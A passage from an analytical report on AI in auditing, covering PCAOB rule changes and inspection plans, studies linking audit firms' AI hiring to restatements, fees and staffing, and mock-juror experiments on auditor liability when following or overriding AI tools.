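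The amendments also require a firm that finds a deficiency to check for similar ones in other audits only if the first one led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion (PCAOB, 2026). The 30-day setting would probably meet this test. If it was the tool's default, hundreds of other teams may have used it too.

The PCAOB dropped a requirement that the largest firms have an independent person evaluate their main judgments about their own quality control. Investor advisers objected that some form of independent challenge is critical, as Ho (2026) reported in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*. Logothetis, the chair, replied that a firm would choose and pay this person, who might therefore be reluctant to challenge it. Botic voted for the amendments but was disappointed that the board had not kept the requirement for the five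 firms that audit more than 500 public companies. An outsider with the right expertise could have asked why a firm tracks how many people use its tools without also tracking the mistakes they make.

Inspections may change as well. In August 2026 the PCAOB (2026) posted staff slides about combining reviews of individual audits with more testing of firms' quality controls. The slides are for discussion, and the board has not adopted them. According to the slides, a firm's use of AI is among the factors that could raise its risk, and controls over AI are likely to be among the key controls inspectors test.

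This makes sense for software, because a flaw in one tool can affect thousands of audits, and an inspector reading a single file may mistake it for one team's error. But inspectors still need to read files to see how people use the tools. Under the staff's illustration, a lower-risk firm that the PCAOB inspects every year would have 10 to 25 ordinary audit reviews, plus others chosen for particular risks or to test key controls. Each Big Four firm had 64 reviews in 2025. If a fifth of a firm's audits were deficient, ten random reviews would have about an 11% chance of finding no deficient audits.

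The staff also propose a new severity scale. An "audit failure" would mean the firm had too little evidence for its opinion and needed to do more work. Some findings that now appear in Part I.A would become "improvement required" because other evidence in the file made them less serious. The wholesaler's 30-day setting might be an audit failure if the matching test was the only check on the timing of sales, but not if the team had also examined December deliveries by hand. The distinction is sensible, but changing the scale now would make it harder to tell whether the improvement in 2025 was real.

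One of the staff's longer-term ideas is to have AI do the first pass of an inspection and a person follow up. Inspectors would then have to decide how much to trust their own tool when it finds nothing wrong. They could fully inspect a random sample of the audits it passes and publish how many deficiencies it missed.

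## Testing whether audit firms' AI investment improves audits

EY credits technology for its better inspection results, but other changes at the firm could also explain them. Researchers have therefore compared AI investment and audit quality across many firms and years. Firms don't publish which tools they use on which audits, so researchers infer AI investment from the people a firm hires. They infer audit quality from the errors its clients later correct in their financial statements.

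The two main studies use data from 2010 to 2019, before the generative AI that auditors use now. Their evidence is about machine-learning tools that match invoices, flag anomalies and pull terms out of contracts.

### Counting AI workers

In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) identified AI workers from more than 310,000 résumés from the 36 largest US audit firms. They used a list of terms, such as "machine learning" and "TensorFlow," that earlier researchers had drawn from job postings for AI work. They counted someone as an AI worker if their job title or description was AI-related, or if they produced an AI patent or publication or won an AI award while in the job.

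By this count, AI workers rose from 0.08% of the firms' employees in 2010 to 0.37% in 2019. At a firm with 40,000 people, that would be a rise from 32 to 148. These numbers are small, but a few specialists can build a tool that thousands of auditors use. Audit partners also told the researchers that staff were the largest cost of investing in AI.

Job postings alone would be a weaker measure of AI investment, because a firm may advertise a job and never fill it. They are more useful for showing which skills a firm wants.

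### Restatements, fees and delays

A restatement is a company's correction of financial statements it has already issued. It usually means that the auditor approved figures containing an error. Restatements are public, so researchers can compare thousands of audits without seeing the auditors' workpapers. Fedyk and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 40 years of enforcement cases and lawsuits, in which restatements consistently predicted the audit failings alleged most often.

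The restatement rate misses errors that nobody finds. Suppose 20% of audited accounts contain an error and people later discover 70% of those, which gives a restatement rate of 14%. The rate would fall to about 9% if better audits left errors in only 13% of accounts, but also if audits were no better and people discovered only 45% of the errors. Relying too much on a tool with a blind spot could therefore make a firm's audits look better, because the tool would probably miss the same error again the next year.

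Researchers use audit fees and reporting delays as proxies for efficiency, because a firm that saves hours with software can charge less or sign its report sooner after the year-end. But fees also reflect the client's risk and bargaining power, and a lower fee may just mean that the team did less work. Delays depend partly on how quickly the client closes its books.

### Fewer restatements at firms that hired more AI workers

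Fedyk and colleagues estimated a regression that, in simplified form, is:

Chance of a restatement = *a* + *b* × (rise in the firm's AI share over three years) + client characteristics + industry and year effects

The client characteristics include size, debt, sales growth and whether the auditor is one of the Big Four. The year effects remove the general trend, so the estimate of *b* comes from comparing clients of different audit firms in the same year. The main test covers 20,010 sets of annual accounts from 2010 to 2017. The researchers stopped in 2017 to leave time for errors to come to light.

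In the regression, when a firm's AI share had risen by one standard deviation more, its clients were 5 percentage points less likely to restate. From a baseline of 14%, the sample average, that would mean about 9 restatements per 100 audits instead of 14. The paper calls this a 5.0% reduction, which could be misread as a fall from 14.0% to 13.3%.

One standard deviation in the AI share of a firm's workforce is only 0.07 percentage points, or 28 extra AI workers at a firm of 40,000. It is hard to believe that hiring 28 people cut restatements by more than a third, unless the hiring was a sign of much larger changes at the firm.

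The researchers tested whether the effect was larger where they would expect AI to help most. It was larger in 2014–2017 than in 2010–2013, and larger for the oldest third of clients (6.5 points), which have more data to analyze, than for the youngest third (4.3 points). After accounting for AI hiring across the whole firm, they found that hiring at the local office made almost no additional difference, which fits partners' accounts of central teams building the tools. However, AI hiring had no significant link with reporting delays or accruals, the accounting adjustments that researchers often use as another sign of audit quality.

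Audit fees were 0.9% lower after one year, 1.5% lower after two and 2.1% lower after three. On the sample's average fee of $2.63 million, that is a saving of about $24,000 after one year and $55,000 after three. Growth in accounting staff, who include tax as well as audit staff, was 3.6 percentage points lower after three years and 7.1 points lower after four, with no significant change before that. Among juniors, it was 5.7 and 11.8 points lower, which matters for training as well as jobs. These staffing results are less certain than the restatement results because they are based on fewer than 140 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

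### More auditors at offices that hired AI workers

Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, dispute the claim that AI displaces auditors. They used about 407,000 résumés covering 648 offices of 163 firms from 2011 to 2019, and treated an office as using AI from the year it hired its first AI employee. They compared changes at those offices with changes at offices that had not yet hired an AI employee. This difference-in-differences design controls for any lasting difference between offices, such as a better local labor market.

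Offices that hired an AI employee later had 4.3% more auditors, or about three more at an average-sized office. The increase came from junior and midlevel auditors.

| Outcome | Fedyk and colleagues: AI share rises by one standard deviation more | Law and Shen: office has hired an AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| All restatements | 5.0 points lower | No significant change |
| Material restatements | 1.4 points lower | 1.2 points lower |
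| Wrong going-concern opinions | No significant link | 0.6 points lower |
| Audit fees | 0.9% lower after one year, 2.1% after three | No significant change |
| Staff | Growth 3.6 points lower after three years, 7.1 after four | 4.3% more auditors |

The disagreement about jobs is smaller than it looks, because Fedyk and colleagues' data show accounting staff still growing, though more slowly than the total workforce. Accounting staff fell from 35.5% of employees to 32.0% between 2010 and 2019, but the total workforce doubled, so their number rose from about 54,000 to 99,000. "Displaces" is therefore a misleading word for this result. Law and Shen also reran the earlier analysis and report that its result on jobs may not hold unless the regression controls for both firm size and Big Four status, which are closely correlated.

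Law and Shen's own estimate is also open to doubt, because an office that is winning work may hire auditors and an AI specialist in the same year. They found no similar increase in tax advisers or consultants, which makes a general expansion of the office less likely, but the audit practice alone could have been growing. To address this, they used the local supply of people with IT degrees to predict which offices would hire AI staff. The resulting estimate is that hiring an AI employee more than doubles the number of auditors, which is not believable, so it supports the direction of the effect at most.

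The job-posting data are more informative about how the work changed. After an office hired an AI employee, its advertisements for the same auditor job were 3.6% more likely to ask for cognitive skills such as problem solving, but no more likely to ask for machine-learning skills. Offices seem to have wanted auditors who could think about a tool's output rather than build the tool.

The studies agree most on material restatements, where a company warns investors not to rely on its earlier statements. Law and Shen's estimate implies a drop in the rate from 3.4% to 2.2%, but the evidence for it is weak. Less serious restatements rose by 1.9 points, which could be chance. If that rise is real, AI may have helped auditors catch the worst errors, or companies may have started classifying more errors as minor. Restatements involving the SEC fell by an estimated 1.0 point from an average of 0.8%,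 which would put the average client's rate below zero, so the estimate cannot be right about the size of the drop.

Law and Shen's other quality measures deserve some caution. A going-concern opinion warns that a company may not survive the next year, and they count the warning as an error if the company does not go bankrupt. Offices with AI staff made fewer of these errors and did not miss more bankruptcies. But a company with a 30% chance of failing deserves a warning even though it will usually survive, so this measure can count a justified warning as an error. Law and Shen also count a clean opinion on internal controls as an error when a statistical model ranks the company among the 1% most likely to have a serious weakness. An auditor could score better on that measure just by agreeing with a similar model.

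### Newer evidence

Some of the newer archival work looks at AI adopted by clients, not auditors. Saleh, Alhaleh and colleagues (2026) study companies' AI investment and audit costs, and argue that the investment requires more audit effort and more people with IT expertise. This extra work could hide savings from the auditor's own tools. Park, Wu and colleagues, in *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, measure clients' AI from the text of their annual reports and separate AI in internal processes from AI in products. This distinction matters because an AI system that posts invoices affects the audit more directly than an AI feature in a phone app.

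Opinions about audit quality are easier to collect. Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) reports a survey in which half of the finance leaders said AI had improved their latest audit. Those audits covered 2024 statements, so they are more recent than anything in the two main studies. An executive can tell whether the auditor asked better questions but usually can't tell how many misstatements the auditor missed.

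Jobs may also be changing in ways neither study found. Bloomberg Law's commentary *AI Is Taking Over Audit Functions. Accounting Needs to Get Ready* (2026) says that KPMG is cutting about 10% of its US audit partners and that firms are stopping graduate hiring. It connects both to AI, but firms cut partners for other reasons too. If AI is causing the partner cuts, the older findings are a poor guide, since neither study found a significant effect on senior staff.

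### Did the hiring cause the improvement?

A well-run firm may hire more AI specialists and also train its staff better, review their work more carefully and turn away riskier clients. Its restatements would then fall even if nobody used the AI tools. Fedyk and colleagues tested part of this by controlling for each firm's hiring of software engineers and data analysts, and the effect of AI barely changed. That makes general spending on technology an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out better training or management.

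Client selection is an especially hard explanation to rule out. EY had dropped some audit clients to improve its work, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains*. If a firm drops its most troublesome clients while hiring AI specialists, the specialists will appear to have improved its audits. The 11 partners Law and Shen interviewed said AI had not changed which clients they accept, but dropping clients for reasons unrelated to AI can produce the same pattern.

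Clients may also adopt AI at the same time as their auditors and so make fewer errors before the audit. Fedyk and colleagues checked this by counting the clients' AI workers. Clients' AI hiring had almost no link with restatements and did not change the estimate for auditors. This is good evidence against the explanation, although a client that buys its AI software may have no AI workers.

The study also has far fewer than 20,010 independent observations. Every client of a firm gets the same AI figure in a given year, and four-fifths of the observations are audits by the Big Four. Most of the evidence therefore comes from four firms over eight years, or 32 AI figures. The researchers' margins of error allow for similarities between one client's accounts in different years, but not between different clients of the same audit firm. If Deloitte's audits improved for some other reason while it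 was hiring quickly, the result could look much more certain than it is.

Hiring AI workers is also a rough measure of how much auditors use AI. Only about a third of the employees in the sample worked in accounting, so some of the AI workers may have been building systems for consulting clients. Smaller firms often buy their tools, and may use AI heavily without employing anyone who mentions it on a résumé. Even at large firms, partners said they had up to 30 or 40 AI tools, some of them optional, and that each partner was expected to use them on at least two or three clients. If these measurement errors are random, the true effect of using AI is probably larger than the estimate. But they may not be random, because firms may try new tools first on clients with clean data.

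Law and Shen warn readers not to treat their findings as causal, and the same caution applies to the other study. The two studies make it less likely that early AI tools seriously damaged audits and give some reason to think the tools helped, but they are much weaker evidence of the size of any benefit.

### Better on average, still over-reliant

Suppose 50 of a firm's 1,000 clients have a material misstatement in their draft accounts. Without a tool, auditors find 30 of these and miss 20. The firm then introduces a tool that flags 40 of the 50, and its auditors follow up every flag, so 10 remain. Without the tool, they would have found 6 of those 10, but they now accept the tool's clean results and find none.

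Missed misstatements have halved from 20 to 10, so a study of restatements could correctly conclude that the tool improved the firm's audits. Yet investors in 6 companies are worse off, because auditors would have caught those errors before they had the tool. If the auditors had kept looking as carefully as before, only 4 misstatements would remain. The 6 errors missed through over-reliance can't be seen in the firm's average, which reflects only the net drop of 10.

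Auditors can also make the opposite mistake, dismissing correct flags, without it showing in the average. If they had dismissed a quarter of the tool's correct flags and still accepted all its clean results, 20 misstatements would remain and the tool would appear to have had no effect.

### What data on each audit would add

Law and Shen could not see which of an office's audits used AI, or which tool they used. A better data set would record which tool ran on which account, with what settings, what it flagged, what the team did about each flag and how many hours the work took. Researchers could then compare audits within one firm and year. Ideally, the firm would have given the tool to randomly chosen teams first, so that its choice of clients would not distort the result.

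Restatements are too rare for most firms to use them to test whether an AI tool improves audits. To detect a fall in the rate of material restatements from 3% to 2%, researchers would need about 3,800 audits with the tool and as many without it. The Big Four together audited about 3,400 public companies a year in the 2010s, so even if they pooled all their audits, collecting enough would take more than two years, and errors could take up to three more to surface. By then the firms would have replaced the tool. Rechecking a random sample of accounts by hand, including some where the tool found nothing, would give an answer sooner.

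The PCAOB is in the best position to organize this testing because it can ask for records that firms would not publish. Its staff and research fellows have already studied midlevel managers and in-house specialists in audits, as the PCAOB's *Publications and Working Papers* page shows. They could study AI tools similarly if firms kept comparable records of how each team used them.

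## How jurors and lawyers judge auditors who used AI

A court judges a single audit that has already gone wrong, unlike studies of restatements, which average over thousands of audits. Investors who lose money because a company's accounts were false may sue the auditor, and a jury may have to decide whether the auditor was right to trust or ignore an AI tool. How auditors expect a jury to judge them can also affect how they use AI on audits that never lead to a lawsuit.

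### What investors have to prove

Negligence in American law generally has five elements, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). The auditor must have owed the investors a duty of care and breached it. The investors must have suffered a loss, and the breach must have caused that loss in fact and be closely enough connected to it in law.

An auditor's use of an AI tool matters most to the standard of care, breach and causation. The standard of care is what a careful and competent auditor would have done in the same circumstances, and professional standards are evidence of it. If the $900,000 revenue entry that scored 12 turned out to be a fake sale, investors would argue that no careful auditor would have relied on a low score after half the accounting department had left. If the jury agreed, it would find that the auditor breached the duty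 by never pulling the contract. But if the customer had helped to forge the contract and the delivery note, reading them might not have revealed the fraud, in which case the breach would not have caused the loss.

An auditor might also try to blame the tool's developer. *Acting with AI* (2026) sets out a framework in which professionals remain responsible for checking a system's advice if the system gave them adequate information about its uncertainty, sources and scope. The developer is more exposed to blame if the system presented a wrong answer with false certainty. A large firm that built its own tool would gain little from this argument because it is also the developer.

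No court appears to have decided a case whose outcome depended on an auditor's AI tool. The closest is a May 7, 2026, decision by a federal court in New York. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the US government had used ChatGPT to sort grants by whether they involved diversity, equity and inclusion. The court found that this raised constitutional problems and said the government "cannot escape liability … by scapegoating ChatGPT." A court would probably give a similar answer to an auditor who blamed a tool, but this case involved neither an audit nor negligence.

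The experiments below concern US trials unless stated otherwise. In the UK, a judge would decide a claim against an auditor without a jury, after hearing from expert accountants. Investors would also find it harder to sue, because the House of Lords held in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) that auditors do not generally owe a duty to people deciding whether to buy shares. The company can still sue. Jones and Highley, lawyers at the UK firm DAC Beachcroft, wrote in July 2026 that ordinary negligence principles will apply to AI-assisted audits. They think a wrong AI result is unlikely to be a defense by itself or to lower the standard of care. They also doubt that liability will shift to technology vendors, whose contracts usually exclude it, though nobody has yet tested this in court.

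### Following or overriding a decision aid

The first experiments studied the structured aids that firms used before AI. In *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995) asked American judges to assess an alleged audit failure. The judges assigned more liability when the auditor had used an aid only partly than when there was no aid. Using the aid fully did not reduce liability when it had failed to isolate the error.

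Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) gave actual jurors a hypothetical lawsuit and varied how reliable the auditor's decision aid was and what the auditor did with it. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors assigned more responsibility to an auditor who had overridden it than to one who had not used it, and less to an auditor who had followed it, even though its recommendation proved wrong. When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference.

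The jurors' reaction is partly sensible, because overriding a reliable aid without a good reason usually makes a judgment worse. But an aid's average reliability is weak evidence that it is right about a client it wasn't built for, and a good auditor may have noticed that the aid didn't suit the client.

Experiments on medical AI show a similar pattern. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation and harmed a patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on experts they appoint.

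The 1,202 American laypeople rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. When the AI recommended the standard dose of chemotherapy, accepting the advice scored 5.45 and rejecting it scored 4.74. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting scored 5.16 and rejecting scored 5.03, close enough to count as equivalent. The 248 German doctors, who stood in for court experts, also thought rejecting standard advice was less reasonable than accepting it (5.31 compared with 6.03).

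If judgments about auditors work the same way, auditors are most at risk of blame when they depart from both the tool and normal practice, for instance by ignoring a flag that the firm's methodology requires them to investigate. An auditor who does the usual test even though the tool marks it as unnecessary should be at much less risk. The German result gives some reason to expect the same in expert-led courts, including those in the UK, but accountants may judge their peers differently than doctors do.

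### When AI raises blame

Jurors seem to judge auditors more harshly when AI does part of the auditor's job. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020), in *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence*, studied an audit in which data analytics had produced many exceptions. Jurors found the auditors more negligent when AI had picked the sample of exceptions to follow up than when members of the audit team had. They thought the auditors had done more to cause the failure and could more easily have foreseen it.

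Negligence ratings were highest when AI made the selection and there was no standard on using data analytics. This result may matter less than it did in 2020 because US auditors can now cite the PCAOB's rule on identified items as a standard. However, the rule does not specifically address AI selection, and a plaintiff's lawyer would readily point that out.

*The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity* (2022) found that jurors were more likely to return a negligence verdict when AI performed a procedure than when human auditors did. The difference was larger for complex tasks, and jurors' trust in the audit approach helped explain it.

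*When Does Reliance on Technology Elevate Auditor Liability?* (2021) reports two experiments with people eligible for jury service, in which relying on technology raised auditors' liability only when the task was subjective and management had committed fraud. It made no difference to liability for objective tasks. Participants seemed to accept technology in general, but not as a replacement for a person who has to exercise judgment and notice signs of deception.

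### When technology lowers it

Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Sanderson (2021) report the most detailed results in *The effects of the internal control opinion*, a working paper on an online experiment with 800 people eligible for jury service. Participants read a trial transcript in which a pension fund sued after a shipping company's auditors missed a material misstatement of revenue. The auditors had either tested a statistical sample of shipping transactions or used software to test all of them. They had also given either a clean opinion on the company's internal controls or an adverse one, which warns that the controls have a serious weakness.

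Overall, 35.1% of participants found the auditor guilty of negligence. The rate was 42.2% when the auditor had used sampling and given a clean opinion on controls. It averaged 31.8% across the two groups in which the auditor had given an adverse opinion, because participants put more of the blame on management and on the investors who had ignored the warning. If the four groups were about equal in size, the rate for full-population testing with a clean opinion would be roughly 35%.

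The researchers also combined each verdict with the participant's confidence in it, on a scale from 0 to 100. With a clean opinion, full-population testing reduced the combined score by 6.3 points compared with sampling. With an adverse opinion, it raised the score by 4.9 points, which the researchers treat as no difference. Neither difference is significant on a two-tailed test, so the evidence that analytics protects auditors is weak. If the reduction with a clean opinion is real, the increase with an adverse opinion may be real too.

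Libby and Witz (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, tested in two experiments how jurors judge auditors who appear too close to their client. They varied whether a person or AI performed the procedures and whether the firm had been careful to look independent. An apparent conflict affected jurors' judgments of liability much less when AI had done the work, because jurors still saw the auditor as objective and trusted the audit more.

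In a summary for practitioners, Libby and Witz describe this as a potential solution to an old dilemma in which firms want good relationships with clients but also need to look unbiased. The benefit to investors is less clear than the benefit to firms. A partner who is too friendly with the finance director can still choose the tool's settings and decide which exceptions matter. If the partner does have a conflict of interest, the software may only make it harder for a jury to see.

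### Why the findings differ

| Study | What the technology replaced | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Olvera and colleagues | The team's own choice of exceptions | Higher |
| *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity* | Auditors performing a procedure | Higher, especially for complex tasks |
| *When Does Reliance on Technology Elevate Auditor Liability?* | Auditors' work on subjective or objective tasks | Higher only for subjective tasks involving management fraud |
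| Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Sanderson | A sample of transactions | Lower, if the opinion on controls was clean |
| Libby and Witz | Procedures by auditors who might have a conflict | Weakens the effect of the apparent conflict |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares the technology with. Full-population software tests more transactions than a sample would, so jurors can see it as extra effort. In the exceptions experiment, the auditors used analytics either way, and the only difference was whether people or AI chose what to look at next. Jurors could easily see the use of AI there as less effort. A firm might test every invoice with software and then let AI choose sixty of the exceptions, and these experiments do not show how a jury would weigh the two together.

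The type of task also matters. Matching shipping records is close to the objective work for which technology made no difference to liability, while valuing a patent or deciding which of a thousand exceptions look suspicious requires judgment. Auditors seem to make a similar distinction, trusting software with structured work but discounting its estimates. A juror who shares that intuition will find it hard to accept that a firm left a judgment to a program.

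Other doubts about the auditor can reverse the comparison. A program looks more neutral to jurors who suspect that a partner is biased, but other jurors may see only that nobody used their own judgment. A warning about internal controls gives jurors someone else to blame, and the testing method then seems to matter less.

Jurors also consider who was in control. Several of these researchers use the culpable control model, a theory from psychology in which people assign blame according to how far someone caused a harm, could have foreseen it and intended it. Using AI could raise or lower the blame, because the auditor did less of the work but also chose to hand it over.

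Kipp, Mauldin and Snow (2020), in *Shifting Human/Technology Agency and Auditor Legal Liability*, studied who or what controls the client's system, rather than the auditor's tool. When people processed the client's transactions, jurors' views of how far the auditor had caused the failure were related to how much testing the auditor had done. When autonomous technology processed them, those views were related instead to jurors' general optimism about technology. This is worrying because jurors might give an auditor no credit for doing more testing.

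Some people blame the software. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault in cases such as a voice-cloning scam and a data loss, and 36% gave some to the AI system. After the researchers told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, some of its share moved to the victim or the person using the AI in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on the method of calculation. An auditor is the tool's user, so blaming the software in court could backfire. However, none of the cases involved a professional, and jurors may expect more of an auditor than of an ordinary user.

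Most of the audit experiments date from before generative AI was common, and views may have changed since. The medical results, at least, held up when researchers repeated the studies in 2023. Most mock jurors decide alone after reading a short case, whereas real jurors hear days of argument and then have to persuade one another.

### How lawyers predict juries

Lawyers settle most lawsuits against auditors before they reach a jury. A settlement depends on what the lawyers think a jury would do, and they can be wrong. In *How Does High Uncertainty in Accounting Estimates Impact Auditor Litigation Risk?*, Fingland, Pickerd and Piercey (2023) summarize an experiment that did not involve AI, which Pickerd and Piercey ran with 87 attorneys and 218 college students acting as mock jurors.

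The students and attorneys all read about a gravel company whose auditors had allegedly failed to notice that its machinery was worth much less than the accounts said. The value came from a model whose assumptions were either simple and predictable or subjective and very uncertain. The income statement showed the disputed item either on its own line or combined with others. The students rated the auditor's negligence from 1 to 10, and the attorneys predicted the students' ratings.

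| Version of the case | Mock jurors' rating | Attorneys' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Own line, low uncertainty | 6.07 | 4.72 |
| Own line, high uncertainty | 5.57 | 4.95 |
| Combined line, low uncertainty | 5.05 | 4.28 |
| Combined line, high uncertainty | 5.46 | 5.65 |

Jurors were harshest when the item had its own line and the estimate was fairly certain. Differences among the other three versions could easily be due to chance. Attorneys expected jurors to be harsher when the estimate was uncertain, so they were willing to concede more on the auditor's behalf in those cases.

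In three of the four versions in the table, the attorneys made the opposite mistake and predicted lower ratings than jurors gave. Their prediction for the first version was 1.35 points too low. A lawyer who is that optimistic might reject a settlement the firm should have accepted. Each prediction comes from no more than 20 attorneys, so the size of the error is uncertain.

Lawyers might misjudge jurors' reactions to AI as well. If they assume that juries hate algorithms, they may settle a defensible case over an invoice-matching tool for too much, or advise the audit firm not to use the tool at all. No study seems to have compared attorneys' predictions of verdicts about AI with jurors' verdicts.

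Plaintiffs' attorneys prefer to give jurors simple, emotional arguments, such as that the company lost millions and the auditor should have caught it, according to an interview published by the Gies College of Business (2025). They often choose where to file the case and can look for jurors who are less likely to follow the technical detail (Gies College of Business, 2024). Full-population testing gives attorneys another simple argument, that the auditor "looked at every sale" and still missed the fake one.

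Participants in the shipping experiment didn't seem to think that way, since they rated the assurance from the two testing methods almost equally, at 5.84 and 5.77 out of 10. But they first had to answer questions about what reasonable assurance means, and a plaintiff's lawyer would probably prefer jurors who hadn't done so.

A tool's output may become an exhibit at trial. *Effects of data visualizations on jurors' judgments* reports that charts that provoked a stronger emotional response led jurors to judge auditors more negligent, but only when the data came from a reliable source. A chart showing sales rising while the number of employees falls could be very damaging to an auditor who had it on file and did nothing.

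### The legal risk of overriding a tool

If jurors punish auditors for overriding a reliable tool, being skeptical of the tool is legally risky, and following it offers some protection even when it is wrong. Auditors appear to respond to this incentive. *Auditors & Decision Aids* describes an experiment in which a decision aid gave 118 audit practitioners an unrealistic recommendation. They relied on the aid more when the risk of litigation was high or the client's internal controls were risky, and when both risks were high they seemed to defer to it. They had little confidence in their final decisions. Those who relied most on the aid believed it would help them defend themselves in court.

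However, the incentive depends on the tool's result. Suppose a tool finds no problem with revenue, but the auditor has doubts. Accepting the result would leave a 4% chance of a material misstatement, and further testing would cut that to 1%. If a jury would find against the auditor in 30% of failures after accepting the tool's result, the chance of a failure followed by a lost verdict is 1.2%. With further testing, it is at most 1%, even if the auditor would lose every case. Extra testing can therefore be legally safer, because it makes the failure that leads to a lawsuit less likely.

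Jurors are more likely to penalize an auditor who dismisses a tool's warning. That auditor does less work than the tool suggested, and if the warning was right, the plaintiff has a record of the warning. The same applies to an auditor who accepts management's estimate of loan losses over the tool's higher one. Fear of a jury might therefore reduce some under-reliance on AI, such as the small adjustments that seniors proposed when the evidence came from an AI system.

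It could also have worse effects. With 22 false positives for every real misstatement, auditors afraid to dismiss any flag might spend their time on harmless entries, or raise the tool's threshold so that they have fewer warnings to explain. If a firm believes that a reliable tool will protect it when a clean result is wrong, it has less reason to pay for the further testing that would catch the error.

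The usual advice is that documenting the reason for overriding an AI tool will protect the auditor. Jones and Highley call robust documentation of professional judgment critical to managing liability. This is sensible, but no experiment appears to have tested whether jurors judge an auditor who overrode an AI tool differently when there is a written reason.

The closest audit study, *Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment of auditor legal culpability* (Brown, Majors and Peecher, 2020), tested a legal rule that stops jurors from second-guessing judgments an auditor made in good faith and on a reasonable basis. The rule reduced the blame jurors gave the audit firm on average. But jurors who still found against the firm wanted it to pay more than did jurors who found against it without the rule. A written reason for a judgment might therefore help an auditor win a case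 but increase the damages if the auditor loses.

Another partial test comes from a mock-jury study in medicine, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). In the study's scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Mock jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once. This suggests that visible checking helps the defendant, even when the defendant reaches the wrong answer.

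Writing down a doubt can also hurt the auditor, because it shows that they saw the danger. The shipping paper describes an experiment by Reffett in which jurors judged auditors more harshly if they had identified and investigated a fraud risk than if they had never noticed it. The extent of the investigation made no difference. But when jurors compared auditors who had investigated with auditors who had not, they were less likely to find the investigators negligent. A defense lawyer should therefore invite the jury to make that comparison.

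For the $900,000 entry, a note saying only "score seems low given staff departures" could be the plaintiff's strongest evidence. A note that also recorded what the auditor then checked, and why the answer was convincing, would give the defense evidence to use. Researchers could test this by giving jurors the same failed audit with no note, a note of the doubt alone, or a note of the doubt and the follow-up. They could also vary whether the auditor accepted or overrode the tool.
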